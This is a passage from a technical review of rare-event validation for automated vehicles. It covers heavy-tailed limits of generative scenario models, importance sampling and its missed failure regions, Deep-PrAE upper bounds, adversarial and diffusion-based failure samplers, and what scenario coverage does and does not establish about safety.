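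To test whether the models had stored these images, the researchers repeatedly applied the denoising network to an image at a fixed noise level and checked whether the image stayed roughly the same. Stored images remain stable at higher noise levels than other images do. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the test detected 88 per cent of the added digits that had never appeared in the samples, but only 22 to 49 per cent of the images from the other three sources.

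The search was for near-copies, so a model that generated different digits would have counted as missing them. Such variation would be welcome in a driving generator. The study still shows that a generator may not produce a rare case even if the case is in its training data or has left a trace in the network.

### Light-tailed noise gives light-tailed output

Most diffusion and flow models turn Gaussian noise into scenarios, and a Gaussian has very thin tails. The probability of a value more than six standard deviations above the mean is about 10⁻⁹ for a Gaussian. It is about 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ for a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common example of a heavy-tailed distribution. By the 3/q rule, a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one such value takes about 3,200 samples from the t distribution and 3 billion from the Gaussian.

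There is a limit to how much a neural network can reshape the noise. A quantity X is heavy-tailed if the average of e^(λX) is infinite for every positive λ, and light-tailed otherwise. A map is *Lipschitz* if, for some fixed number M, its output never moves more than M times as far as its input. *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2019) proved that a Lipschitz map of light-tailed noise always produces a light-tailed output.

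The idea of the proof is simple in one dimension. Because the slope is at most M, T(z) is at most T(0) + M|z|, and therefore

e^(λT(z)) ≤ e^(λT(0)) × e^(λM|z|).

If both tails of the noise are light, the average of e^(c|z|) is finite for some positive c. Choosing λ = c/M then makes the average of the right-hand side finite. The average of the left-hand side is therefore finite too, so the output is light-tailed. With several dimensions, the length of the noise vector replaces |z|.

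Jaini and colleagues also demonstrated the effect by training Real-NVP on 10,000 points drawn from a two-dimensional t distribution with two degrees of freedom. Real-NVP is a *normalizing flow*, a model that turns noise into data through a series of reversible steps. On a scale where larger numbers mean heavier tails, the data scored 0.81 and the Gaussian noise 0.15. The trained model also scored 0.15, whether it had two, three or five blocks of steps.

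Tam and Dunson (2025), in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*, extended the result to other kinds of generator. For Gaussian noise and any finite feed-forward network with the usual activation functions, they proved that in any direction

probability of an output at least t from its mean ≤ 2 × e^(−t²/C²).

The constant C grows with the network's steepest slope, the spread of the noise and the number of outputs. The result applies to the standard forms of generative adversarial networks, which are trained against a second network that classifies scenarios as real or generated, and of variational autoencoders, which decode scenarios from a short list of random numbers. More training data or a larger network may change C but cannot make the tail heavy.

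Diffusion models add fresh noise at each step, so their output does not depend on the starting noise alone. Tam and Dunson therefore combined the starting noise and all the later noise into one long Gaussian vector. The finished sample is a Lipschitz function of that vector, and its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the constants for the individual steps. They also trained a diffusion model and several adversarial networks on 10,000 points drawn from a Cauchy distribution, which has even heavier tails than the t distributions above. The generated points matched the centre of the distribution well but included no outliers.

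That product of slopes can be large. If each of 100 steps has a limit of 1.05, the limit for the whole model is about 130, and the theorem would allow fairly high probabilities far from the centre. For the t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of one, an increasing map from Gaussian noise needs a slope of about 0.6 at the centre, 7 at six standard deviations, and nearly 100 at the value that only one draw in a million exceeds, some 60 standard deviations out. A network with a finite slope could therefore reproduce this tail as far as one draw in a million, but it would have to learn a very steep slope where there are hardly any training examples.

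### Which generators the theorem covers

*Fat-Tailed Variational Inference with Anisotropic Tail Adaptive Flows* (Liang, Hodgkinson and Mahoney, 2022) lists the conditions under which popular flows are Lipschitz. Neural spline flows and residual flows, among others, always are. Others, including Real-NVP and Glow, are Lipschitz if their scaling factors are bounded and their shifts have limited slope. The original formula for Real-NVP can produce heavy tails because it contains an exponential. However, Jaini and colleagues found that this made training unstable, and developers normally limit the scaling factor.

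Hassidof and colleagues proved full support by assuming that the network's directions change at a limited rate from place to place. The theorem covers flow matching under the same assumption, which therefore also guarantees that the probability falls off quickly far from the centre.

Many traffic generators use attention layers, which let each road user's predicted movement depend on the others. Standard attention has no overall limit on its slope unless something, often a normalisation layer, bounds its inputs. A developer has to check that the inputs are bounded before applying the theorem.

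Token-based generators have a finite vocabulary of movements, so their outputs are bounded and therefore light-tailed. Within those bounds they can assign any probabilities to the tokens, and errors come from the data and the objective. Bounded noise restricts continuous models more severely. *Pareto GAN* (Huster, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) trained an adversarial network with uniform noise on data from two overlapping Cauchy distributions, and every sample the network generated lay between −15 and 15. Beyond such a limit, the generator's probability density q is exactly zero.

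### Generators designed for heavy tails

The most direct remedy is to start with heavy-tailed noise. Jaini and colleagues replaced the Gaussian with a Student t distribution and learned its degrees of freedom during training. In the Real-NVP experiment, this raised the model's tail score from 0.15 to 0.80, close to the data's 0.81. One weakness is that all directions share the same tail. If braking had a heavy tail and steering a light one, the model would misrepresent at least one of them. Liang and colleagues therefore gave each dimension its own degrees of freedom.

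Hickling and Prangle found that extreme inputs make neural networks hard to train. They kept Gaussian noise as the input and added a final layer, with adjustable parameters, that stretches Gaussian tails into heavy ones. The rest of the network never processes an extreme value.

Pachebat (2026), in *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching*, transforms the data before training instead. Each value x becomes

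φ(x) = sign(x) × log(1 + |x|),

an ordinary flow-matching model learns the transformed data, and the program reverses the transformation after sampling. If the probability of exceeding t shrinks like t^(−α), the logarithm has a tail that shrinks like e^(−αy), which is much easier to learn. The program estimates the heaviness of each variable's tail from its largest values and leaves light-tailed variables unchanged.

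The benchmark had 144 synthetic configurations with 10 to 100 variables, and the models trained on 10,000 points at a time. Seventy per cent of the variables had heavy tails, with α between 1.5 and 2.5, and the rest were Gaussian. The table gives results for two of the three types of dependence between variables. "Worst 1 per cent" is the median relative error in the average of the most extreme 1 per cent of values. A serious failure is a run whose output was further than a fixed threshold from the true heavy-tailed distributions.

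| Method | Worst 1 per cent, 10 variables | Worst 1 per cent, 100 variables | Serious failures, α = 1.5, 10 variables | Serious failures, α = 1.5, 100 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log transformation | 23% | 27% | 14% | 2% |
| Final stretching layer | 49% | 68% | 32% | 46% |
| Heavy-tailed noise | 42% | 71% | 8% | 59% |

With α = 2, the log transformation had no serious failures. It was slightly worse than the stretching layer on the Gaussian variables and, with 50 or more variables, at reproducing which variables become extreme together. Pachebat reports that all methods perform poorly when α is below 1, and that above about 200 variables the network architecture becomes the main limit. Two hundred is a small number for traffic data. Ten vehicles with two coordinates each, recorded ten times a second for nine seconds, make 1,800 variables, though compression can reduce this.

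The log transformation does not remove the limit completely. If the flow is Lipschitz, its output has Gaussian-like tails on the log scale, which become lognormal-like when the transformation is reversed. Huster and colleagues had already observed that exponentiating a generator's output improves the tail but still produces too few extreme values. The transformation helps in practice because it reduces the slope the map needs. For the t distribution above, the required slope at the one-in-a-million level falls from nearly 100 to about 1.6.

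### Do heavy tails matter if speeds and distances are bounded?

No car brakes at 100 metres per second squared, and gaps between vehicles cannot be negative. A bounded quantity is light-tailed by definition, so the theorem does not rule out a Lipschitz generator matching any real distribution of braking or speed, and results about behaviour at infinity have little bearing on road traffic. But a Gaussian tail and a heavier one can still differ enormously at values well within the physical limits.

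Suppose that deviations from the average braking of the car ahead follow a t distribution with three degrees of freedom and a standard deviation of 1 metre per second squared, except that deviations beyond 9 are impossible. This distribution is bounded, so it is light-tailed. Deviations between 6 and 9 have a probability of about 6.6 × 10⁻⁴. A Gaussian with the same standard deviation gives a probability of about 10⁻⁹, which is about 670,000 times too low. A network could learn the correct shape with a slope of no more than about 11, but only six or seven of 10,000 recordings would fall in the range where it needs that slope, so the shortage of examples is a greater obstacle here than the theorem.

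Whether a generator needs a heavy-tailed distribution also depends on which variables it produces. Engineers often measure danger by the inverse of the time to collision, which is the closing speed divided by the gap. This number grows without limit as the gap shrinks to zero. A generator that produced it directly would need a heavy tail, but one that produces positions could get the same tail from a bounded distribution of gaps, as long as it gave very small gaps the right probability.

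Many dangerous events are unusual combinations of moderate values. Suppose one cut-in in a thousand is very late and one in a thousand is followed by hard braking. If the two are unrelated, they occur together in one cut-in in a million. If the same traffic jam always causes both, they occur together in one in a thousand. A generator could match each frequency exactly and still get the frequency of the combination wrong by a factor of 1,000.

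A generator fed heavy-tailed noise can still misrepresent how extreme values occur together. In *A VAE Approach to Sample Multivariate Extremes*, Lafon, Naveau and Fablet (2023) studied ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear, with independent heavy-tailed inputs and non-negative outputs. They proved that the most extreme outputs concentrate along at most as many directions as there are noise inputs, because an extreme output usually comes from a single extreme input, and the network responds linearly to an input that large. In a traffic model of this type, extreme values of two variables would tend to occur together only in a few fixed proportions. Lafon and colleagues avoid this by generating the size and direction of an extreme event separately. They tested their method on synthetic data and on river flows along the Danube.

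### Tests on driving generators

Few studies have checked whether learned driving generators produce rare events at the right frequency. The closest comparisons cover moderately unusual events, mixtures of crash types, or simulators that developers had adjusted to match accident statistics.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How corner is a corner case?*, measured how severe generated motorway scenarios are compared with real traffic in the same situation. They used post-encroachment time, the interval between one vehicle leaving a patch of road and another entering it. How unusual a short interval is depends on the traffic. In the highD recordings, 32 per cent of scenes with three to five vehicles had an interval of one second or less, compared with 61 per cent of scenes with nine or more. They therefore trained a model to predict the distribution of this interval from the preceding second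 of driving, and gave each generated scenario a percentile in that distribution.

In one evaluation, researchers requested the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles of severity in 96 traffic situations, with three attempts at each. Their own generator, which they steer towards the requested value during sampling, came within five percentile points of it in 98.75 per cent of cases. Three existing generators that cannot be given a target severity, TrafficGen, CTG++ and STRIVE, came that close in 13 to 16 per cent. Even a generator that matched the reference distribution perfectly would do so only about 10 per cent of the time, because its samples would be spread evenly over the percentiles, so the low scores do not show that these three misrepresent traffic.

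In a second, more informative test, Liu and colleagues drew 15 samples for each situation and checked whether any came close to the request. A perfect generator with independent samples would succeed about 79 per cent of the time. CTG++ succeeded in 34 per cent of cases and STRIVE in 25 per cent, which suggests that their samples cover only part of what could happen next. However, the reference distribution is itself an estimate, and errors in it would also lower these scores. The highest request was the 90th percentile, so the test did not cover events rarer than about one in ten.

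A generator can match common traffic statistics and still get the frequency of rare events wrong. *RADE* (2025) presents a diffusion model with an adjustable level of risk, whose generated traffic closely matched real distances between vehicles at different risk settings. Between the lowest and highest settings, however, the density of near-misses with a post-encroachment time under 0.4 seconds more than doubled, and the share of simulation runs that ended in a crash rose from 20.6 to 50.6 per cent. At most one of these crash rates can be correct, and the match in distances doesn't show which is closer to the real rate.

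Another approach is to compare only the crashes. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) sorts real and generated crashes into 16 types and measures the total variation distance between the two mixtures. Leaving out non-crash scenarios avoids much of the weakness of total variation for rare events, because crashes are no longer a small share of the data. The study's own system, CrashSim, matched the real mixture closely, partly because it uses that mixture as an input. STRIVE and another generator, LD-Scene, differed substantially from the real mixture on several types. The comparison doesn't measure how often crashes happen, so a generator that produces a hundred times too many crashes could still have the right mixture.

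Developers can instead correct the frequencies directly. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) warns that a simulator can reproduce ordinary driving realistically and still get the rate of dangerous events wrong, because recordings contain so few of them. Its method adjusts the probability of each type of human error until the simulated frequencies of crash types match real statistics. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) applies this method to a simulation of Mcity, an American test site, and compares the statistics of the simulated dangerous events with real data.

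Matching totals in this way corrects a known error, but the same totals cannot then be used as an independent test. Details within a crash type may also remain wrong. For example, a simulator could produce the right number of rear-end collisions but have most of them occur at speeds that are too low.

A direct test would compare the generated and real frequencies of events that were not used in training or calibration. To measure a frequency of 10⁻⁶ per encounter to within about 20 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, a developer would need about 100 occurrences, or about 100 million independent encounters on the road. A generator can produce that many scenarios given enough computing time, so the amount of road data limits how rare the tested events can be.

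## Can rare failures be estimated by sampling them more often?

Measuring how often a vehicle fails takes many more runs than finding a single failure. *Importance sampling* can reduce the number of runs from a hundred million to a few hundred. It draws dangerous scenarios more often than they occur on the road and weights each result to correct for this. The weighted estimate is correct on average, but a single experiment can miss an entire kind of failure and still have a small estimated error.

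### The cost of plain sampling

Assume for now that a developer knows the road distribution exactly and can sample from it. Plain Monte Carlo estimation draws n scenarios, runs them all and divides the number of failures by n. Writing p for p(F), the expected number of failures is np and its variance is np(1 − p). The standard error (the typical size of the chance error), as a fraction of p, is therefore

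√((1 − p) / (np)) ≈ 1/√(np).

Estimating a failure probability p with an error of 10 per cent requires about 100 observed failures. If p is 10⁻⁶, that takes 10⁸ runs, or nearly 12 days on a thousand machines at ten seconds a test. If p is 10⁻⁸, it takes more than three years on the same machines. By the 3/q rule, about 3 million runs give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure when p is 10⁻⁶, so measuring the rate takes about 30 times as many runs as finding a single failure.

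### Weighting the results

In importance sampling, the developer draws scenarios from a different distribution q, which makes dangerous ones more common. A failure in scenario x then counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1:

estimate of p(F) = (1/n) × [sum of p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) over the samples that fail].

If q makes a scenario a thousand times more common than it is on the road, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The average contribution of one sample is

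∫ over F of q(x) × p(x)/q(x) dx = ∫ over F of p(x) dx = p(F).

The cancellation works only if q is above zero wherever failing scenarios have a positive probability on the road. This condition, positive-probability coverage, makes the estimate *unbiased*, meaning correct on average over many repetitions of the experiment. If q is zero on some part B of F, no sample lands there, and the estimate converges to p(F) − p(B). Top-k sampling, clipped accelerations and plausibility filters can all break the condition.

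Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, apply the condition only to the failure set, so the sampling distribution q may be zero for harmless scenarios. A developer can set q to zero only for scenarios already known to be harmless.

The ideal q would produce only failures, in the same proportions as on the road. Every weight would then equal p(F), and a single run would give the exact answer. Building this distribution requires knowing F and p(F), so practical methods approximate it.

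### Half the failures, with a small error

Suppose a single number x describes how the car ahead changes speed, and on the road x follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The vehicle fails if x exceeds 4.75, which has a probability of about 1.02 × 10⁻⁶. The developer samples from a Gaussian centred at 4.75, so half of the runs fail. The weight of each failure is

p(x)/q(x) = e^(−4.75x + 4.75²/2),

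which is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ at the boundary and smaller beyond it. The variance of one weighted result is about 5.4 times the square of its mean, so the relative standard error is √(5.4/n). An error of 10 per cent takes about 540 runs, which one machine can finish in an hour and a half.

If the vehicle also fails when x is below −4.75, perhaps because the car ahead speeds away and reveals a stationary one, the true failure probability doubles to about 2.03 × 10⁻⁶. The estimate is still unbiased because the sampling density is positive everywhere. But the sampler produces a value below −4.75 only about once in 10²¹ draws, or once in 30 million years at a million draws a second. Such a draw would have a weight of nearly 10¹⁵, which keeps the estimate correct on average.

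An experiment with 540 runs will almost certainly miss the second region and give an estimate of about 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, half the true value, with an apparent error of 10 per cent. With 54,000 runs, the apparent error would fall to 1 per cent, but the estimate would still be half the true value.

The underestimate is much worse if the second region begins at −3.8. That region then has a probability of 7.2 × 10⁻⁵, and the true total is 72 times the reported one. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result for a vehicle that fails above γ or below −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, and a sampler centred at γ. Unless the number of runs grows exponentially with γ, the estimate settles near the probability of the upper region alone, and the error calculated from the samples looks acceptable.

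Sampling equally from two Gaussians, centred at 4.75 and −4.75, would solve the original problem with about 540 runs in total. To choose those centres, the developer has to know that the second region exists.

### When a missed region matters

Bai and colleagues argue that the usual advice to cover every failure region is too cautious. If the second region in the example began at −6, it would add only 0.1 per cent to the total, and the developer could ignore it. They tested this on a ten-step random walk that fails if its running total ever exceeds a limit. Its failure region has ten important points, one for each step at which the limit can be crossed. With 10,000 samples, a sampler aimed at the most important point estimated the failure probability at 9.15 × 10⁻⁸, and one aimed at all ten estimated it at 9.23 × 10⁻⁸. A much larger run gave 9.51 × 10⁻⁸, which was within both samplers' 95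 per cent intervals. The single-point sampler's interval was less than half as wide as the ten-point sampler's.

They then counted crossings of the negative limit as failures too. The sampler aimed at one point gave an estimate of 9.4 × 10⁻⁸, with an interval of ± 0.6 × 10⁻⁸, and the sampler that covered both sides gave 19.3 × 10⁻⁸. Bai and colleagues consider an error of this size tolerable because the estimate still has the right order of magnitude. A regulator comparing a crash rate with a limit might disagree, since a factor of two could decide whether the rate is within the limit.

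Covering every region can also be impractical. In another of their experiments, the failure was a small neural network misreading a handwritten digit after random noise altered the image's 784 pixels. Finding the first 100 important points took a week, and the total number remained unknown. Estimates based on 1 to 41 points were nearly identical and agreed with plain sampling where that was feasible. To decide whether missed regions matter for an automated vehicle, a developer would have to know how probable those regions are, but the samples contain no information about regions they never reached.

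As a precaution, the developer can draw a tenth of the samples from the road distribution itself. No weight can then exceed 10, and a sample falls below −4.75 about once in ten million draws instead of once in 10²¹. This sets a minimum sampling probability, like the uniform samples that Ichter and colleagues added to their robot planner. But ten million runs is far more than 540, so a developer who runs enough tests to benefit from this minimum loses most of the saving in runs.

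### Searching for the failure regions

Two general methods can find failures when the tester doesn't know in advance which scenarios cause them. The *cross-entropy method* starts with an easier target, such as coming within five metres of another car. It draws samples, keeps the most dangerous ones, fits a new sampling distribution to them and repeats with a stricter target until collisions are common. *Multilevel splitting* divides a rare event into a series of more common steps. It estimates the probability of reaching each step by continuing from runs that reached the previous one, then multiplies these probabilities. For example, six steps with a probability of one tenth each give a probability of 10⁻⁶.

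Both methods can miss a failure region. If near-misses at the first target mostly involve hard braking by the car ahead, later samples will concentrate on braking. Those samples may no longer include a different failure that becomes dangerous only in its last moments.

### A bound that is meant to err upwards

In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) proposed Deep-PrAE, a method that aims for an upper bound on the failure probability instead of an exact estimate. It relies on *dominating points*, the most probable points in different parts of the failure region. For independent standard Gaussian variables, the most important one is the failure nearest the centre. Each dominating point has a plane through it at right angles to the line from the centre, and every failure must lie on or beyond at least one of these planes. If a Gaussian is centred at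 a dominating point, weights beyond that point's plane can't exceed the weight at the point, which prevents weights like the 10¹⁵ above.

A sampler that mixes Gaussians centred at all the dominating points has what Arief and colleagues call an *efficiency certificate*, meaning that the number of samples needed for a given relative error grows no faster than some power of log(1/p), where p is the failure probability. When p falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², plain sampling needs a million times as many samples, while log(1/p) only doubles.

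Deep-PrAE first collects samples with a method such as cross-entropy, runs them and labels each one safe or failing. It then assumes that the failure region is *orthogonally monotone*, meaning that if a scenario fails, every scenario at least as extreme in all parameters fails too. In the cut-in example, more extreme means a smaller gap and a higher closing speed. Under this assumption, a vehicle that passes with a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 8 metres per second must also pass at 30 metres and 6 metres per second. Each passed test therefore certifies a rectangle of milder scenarios as safe.

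The program trains a neural network to separate safe scenarios from failures, then adjusts the network's threshold until everything it labels safe lies inside the certified rectangles. The region labelled as failing then contains every true failure, along with some safe scenarios. An optimiser finds the dominating points of this enlarged region one by one, and importance sampling estimates the region's probability. The sampling needs no further driving simulations, because the network classifies each sample as safe or failing.

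The result has a *relaxed efficiency certificate*:

probability that the estimate is below (1 − ε) × p(F) ≤ δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the estimate has at most a 5 per cent chance of being more than 10 per cent too low. The certificate does not limit overestimation, but a second calculation from inside the failure region gives a lower bound for comparison.

Treating everything outside the rectangles as failing would also give a valid upper bound, without a neural network. But the edge of this region is jagged, and every corner can add a dominating point. In a two-parameter experiment, this approach produced 64 dominating points, while using the network gave the correct two.

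### How well the bound worked

The two-parameter experiment had a failure probability as low as 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴. A cross-entropy method that used a single Gaussian found only one of the two dominating points and underestimated the probability by about 50 per cent, though its reported error was usually below 5 per cent. Multilevel splitting underestimated it by 30 to 40 per cent. Deep-PrAE's upper and lower bounds enclosed the true value, even though it started from samples drawn by the same cross-entropy method.

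The longer paper by Arief, Bai and colleagues added harder cases. In one, failure meant leaving a five-dimensional ball, so every point on the surface was a dominating point. Cross-entropy methods with 25, 50 and 75 Gaussians all underestimated the failure probability, which was 1.18 × 10⁻⁸. Deep-PrAE gave valid upper bounds using 49 to 153 dominating points, depending on the size of its network. In another case, a random walk, Deep-PrAE's upper bounds were up to 2.5 times the true value.

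The driving experiment simulated an automated car following a human driver for 60 seconds. The driver ahead changed acceleration at random every four seconds, so 15 numbers described each scenario. Deep-PrAE used 42 dominating points, compared with 5,644 for the approach without a network. Arief and colleagues report that checking whether the crash probability was below 10⁻⁸ took 1,000 simulation runs and about 400 seconds, whereas plain sampling would have taken 3.7 months.

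This experiment provides weaker evidence than the others because nobody knew the true crash probability. Plain sampling never produced a crash, so the researchers could only compare the methods with one another. The automated car was also a simple formula for keeping a safe distance, without cameras or a learned planner. In the setting used for the time comparison, it could brake at no more than 2 metres per second squared, far less than a real car can. To check that the failure region was monotone, the researchers plotted slices through pairs of the first five parameters, holding the others fixed.

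For real vehicles, the main question is whether failures are monotone. Suppose a perception fault causes crashes only at gaps between 30 and 35 metres. After a passed test at 20 metres, the method would wrongly treat those gaps as safe, and its upper bound could be below the true probability of failure. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't apply to such systems and suggest learning a new set of parameters in which the failures would be monotone. The method also needs a known, light-tailed distribution of scenarios. The first paper assumes a Gaussian, and the longer one extends the theory to other light-tailed distributions.

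### Traffic that learns to cause crashes

Researchers applied these ideas to automated driving well before Deep-PrAE. In 2018, O'Kelly and co-authors published a rare-event simulation method for vehicle testing that used cross-entropy to choose the sampling distribution and importance weights to estimate the accident probability. That year, Koren and co-authors applied *adaptive stress testing* to automated vehicles. This method uses reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for good results, to search for a likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. It finds a crash for engineers to study but doesn't estimate how often crashes occur.

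*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) combined a learned adversary with importance sampling. The researchers started from a model of ordinary traffic based on recorded driving and trained the surrounding vehicles to choose when to behave dangerously. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly for this task because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and provides no information about crashes. The researchers removed the uneventful moments from the training data, which is why they call the method *dense*. A test vehicle then meets more rare events in less time (Michigan Engineering, 2023). They reported that testing became 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient. They also drove a real automated vehicle on motorway and urban test tracks while adding simulated traffic through augmented reality.

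A traffic scenario consists of a starting situation followed by many actions, so its weight is a product of ratios, one for each action whose probability the adversary has changed. Suppose a car would cut in with a probability of 1 in 10,000 at one moment, and the adversary raises this to 1 in 10. The scenario's weight is then multiplied by 0.001 if the car cuts in and by 1.11 if it doesn't. Changing one moment in this way is harmless, but changing 50 would give an uneventful run a weight of about 190 and a run with a single cut-in a weight of about 0.17. Weights that vary this much make the estimate less precise, so an adversary should intervene only at the few moments that matter.

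*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, from the same research group, proposes an independent test that uses this approach in one of its two parts. The Behavioral Competency Test checks whether a vehicle passes set scenarios, much like a driving examination. The Driving Intelligence Test places the vehicle in simulated traffic with a learned adversary and uses importance sampling to estimate a crash rate. Neither part requires access to the vehicle's software.

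The paper also cites a study in which more than 90 per cent of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Adversarial sampling makes other drivers more dangerous, which does not make a crash more frequent if it begins with the ADS misreading a road sign on a quiet street. At best, such failures would appear about as often as in plain sampling, and a short accelerated test would probably miss them.

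### Diffusion models that generate failures

In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model to generate failures directly. They simulated a car crossing a four-way junction while another vehicle approached. The car measured the other vehicle's position and speed with random errors, and the model learned to generate sequences of errors that caused a collision.

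Training needed no recorded crashes. The program started with random measurement errors and kept the tenth of the runs in which the vehicles came closest. It trained the diffusion model on these runs, used it to search for closer encounters, and repeated the process. The researchers trained a separate model for each road from which the other vehicle could arrive. To check the results, they ran plain simulations on a computer cluster for three weeks. The last column of the table scores how much of the variety among the known collisions the models reproduced.

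| Other vehicle's road | Plain runs | Collisions | Plain collision rate | Diffusion collision rate | Variety reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 707.2 million | 1,028 | 1.45 × 10⁻⁶ | 21.3% | 0.80 |
| North | 2.5 million | 1,892 | 7.57 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.48% | 0.90 |
| West | 50 million | 1,083 | 2.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.94% | 0.43 |
| East | 11 million | 1,017 | 9.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.60% | 0.78 |

For the southern road, the diffusion model made collisions about 147,000 times more common, while a cross-entropy method found none. For the northern road, collisions became only about six times more common. Wang and colleagues describe the variety as high in all four cases, which overstates it for the western road. They could calculate the variety score there only because they had already found more than a thousand collisions by plain sampling. A developer who used the model to avoid that much sampling wouldn't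 know which collisions it had missed.

The diffusion collision rates also don't measure how often the car would crash in use. The highest of these rates was on the southern road, where crashes were rarest. To estimate the crash rate in use from these samples, the developer would need to calculate p(x)/q(x), which requires the probability density that the model gives each sequence of errors. A diffusion model produces samples easily, but their exact density is much harder to calculate.

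*Falsification*, the search for any input that makes a system fail, doesn't need these weights. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) analyses a simple case in which failures occur only under a set of conditions A, which has probability δ. When those conditions hold, the system fails with probability ε. Plain sampling then takes 1/(δε) runs on average to find a failure, which is a million runs if δ = 10⁻⁴ and ε = 0.01. If a guided sampler raises the probability of A to one half and leaves everything else unchanged, the average falls to 200 runs. Engineers would see failures in about 0.5 per cent of guided runs, but they could convert this figure into the true rate of 10⁻⁶ only if they knew δ.

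Failure samplers can miss regions for the same reason as other search methods. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) reports an attempt to train one model for all four roads of a junction. Collisions with vehicles from the north were far more common than the rest, so they soon dominated the training data, and the model missed the others. The researchers solved this by training one model per road. The roads were an obvious way to divide the problem, but a developer may not know how to divide the failures of a complete ADS.

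Normalizing flows, which transform noise through reversible steps, do provide an exact density, so they can be used for estimation. In *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, Helal and Elvira (2026) train several flows together and penalize overlap so that the flows spread over different failure regions. During training, some samples come from a broad distribution in order to find regions the flows haven't reached. The final estimate uses samples from the trained flows alone, so the broad distribution no longer keeps the sampling probability above a minimum. If every flow has missed a region by then, the estimate can be too low, as in the Gaussian example. Helal and Elvira tested the method on general reliability problems, not on driving.

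### When the reference probabilities are wrong

So far, p has been known exactly, but in practice a developer has to replace it with a model r, such as a generator trained on recordings. The weights become r(x)/q(x), q cancels as before, and the estimate converges to r(F). *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* lists biases in behaviour, motion and the mix of scenarios among the limitations of existing crash simulations, and any of these biases could make r(F) differ from p(F).

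In the braking example from the previous section, deviations of 6 to 9 metres per second squared had a probability of 6.6 × 10⁻⁴, but a Gaussian gave only about 10⁻⁹. Suppose the vehicle fails in exactly these cases and the developer uses the Gaussian as the reference. After about 690 runs, importance sampling centred at 6 would give a failure probability of about 10⁻⁹, with an apparent error of 10 per cent. A million runs would reduce the apparent error to about 0.3 per cent, but the estimate would still be 670,000 times too low.

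When a better model of the road becomes available, the developer can keep the simulation results and recalculate their weights, because whether the vehicle fails in a given scenario doesn't depend on how common that scenario is. With the correct distribution, the same 690 runs would give an estimate of 6.6 × 10⁻⁴ with an error of about 6 per cent. This works only if the original sampling included the scenarios that matter under the new model.

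## What does coverage establish about the vehicle's safety?

Positive-probability coverage guarantees only that a generator will produce, for example, a flooded road if sampling continues without limit. To conclude that the vehicle is safe on flooded roads, a developer must also show that the sample actually drawn contains floods, that the vehicle encounters them in simulation, and that it passes throughout the range of possible floods when its behaviour is judged by the right criterion. The simulator must also accurately predict what would happen in real water, and the developer must know how often real floods occur.

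### From generated to safe

| Step | What can go wrong with a flooded road | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | The sample contains no flood | A count of floods in the sample, or a lower bound on q |
| Run | The vehicle turns off before it reaches the water | Records of what happened in each run |
| Judged correctly | The test checks only for collisions, so driving into deep water counts as a pass | A comparison of the criterion with known accidents and traffic law |
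| Passed throughout | The vehicle stops when driving at 25 mph but not at 40 | Many tests at different speeds, depths and light levels |
| Simulated faithfully | Simulated water gives different sensor readings from real water | The same tests in simulation and on a track |
| Weighted by exposure | The developer underestimates how often roads flood | Weather and traffic data for the ODD |

The chances of success at each step multiply. Suppose a vehicle has a fault that makes it drive into certain floods. The sample has a 95 per cent chance of containing such a flood, and the vehicle then has a 90 per cent chance of reaching the water. If it does, the simulator has a 50 per cent chance of reproducing the failure, and the criterion then has an 80 per cent chance of flagging it. The developer's chance of finding the fault is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 34 per cent. Generating more floods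 could raise this to at most 36 per cent if the other figures stay the same.

A test with a poor pass criterion can miss a failure even if the simulator reproduces it perfectly. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes 11 incidents in October and November 2026 in which Waymo robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes. None led to a collision or an injury, so a test that looked only for collisions would have passed all of them. A test can also miss a failure by ending too early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, 2025) covers an earlier Waymo recall, which concerned vehicles that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. A test that ended once the car had stopped would have missed this.

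Other failures happen only in some scenarios within a category. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a robotaxi was following a police officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A developer could have tested "officer directs traffic" many times without ever including a blocked view.

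### What a run of passes shows

Suppose a vehicle fails in an unknown fraction f of the scenarios in a category. If it passes m independent tests from that category, the reasoning behind the 3/q rule shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that

f ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≤ 3/m.

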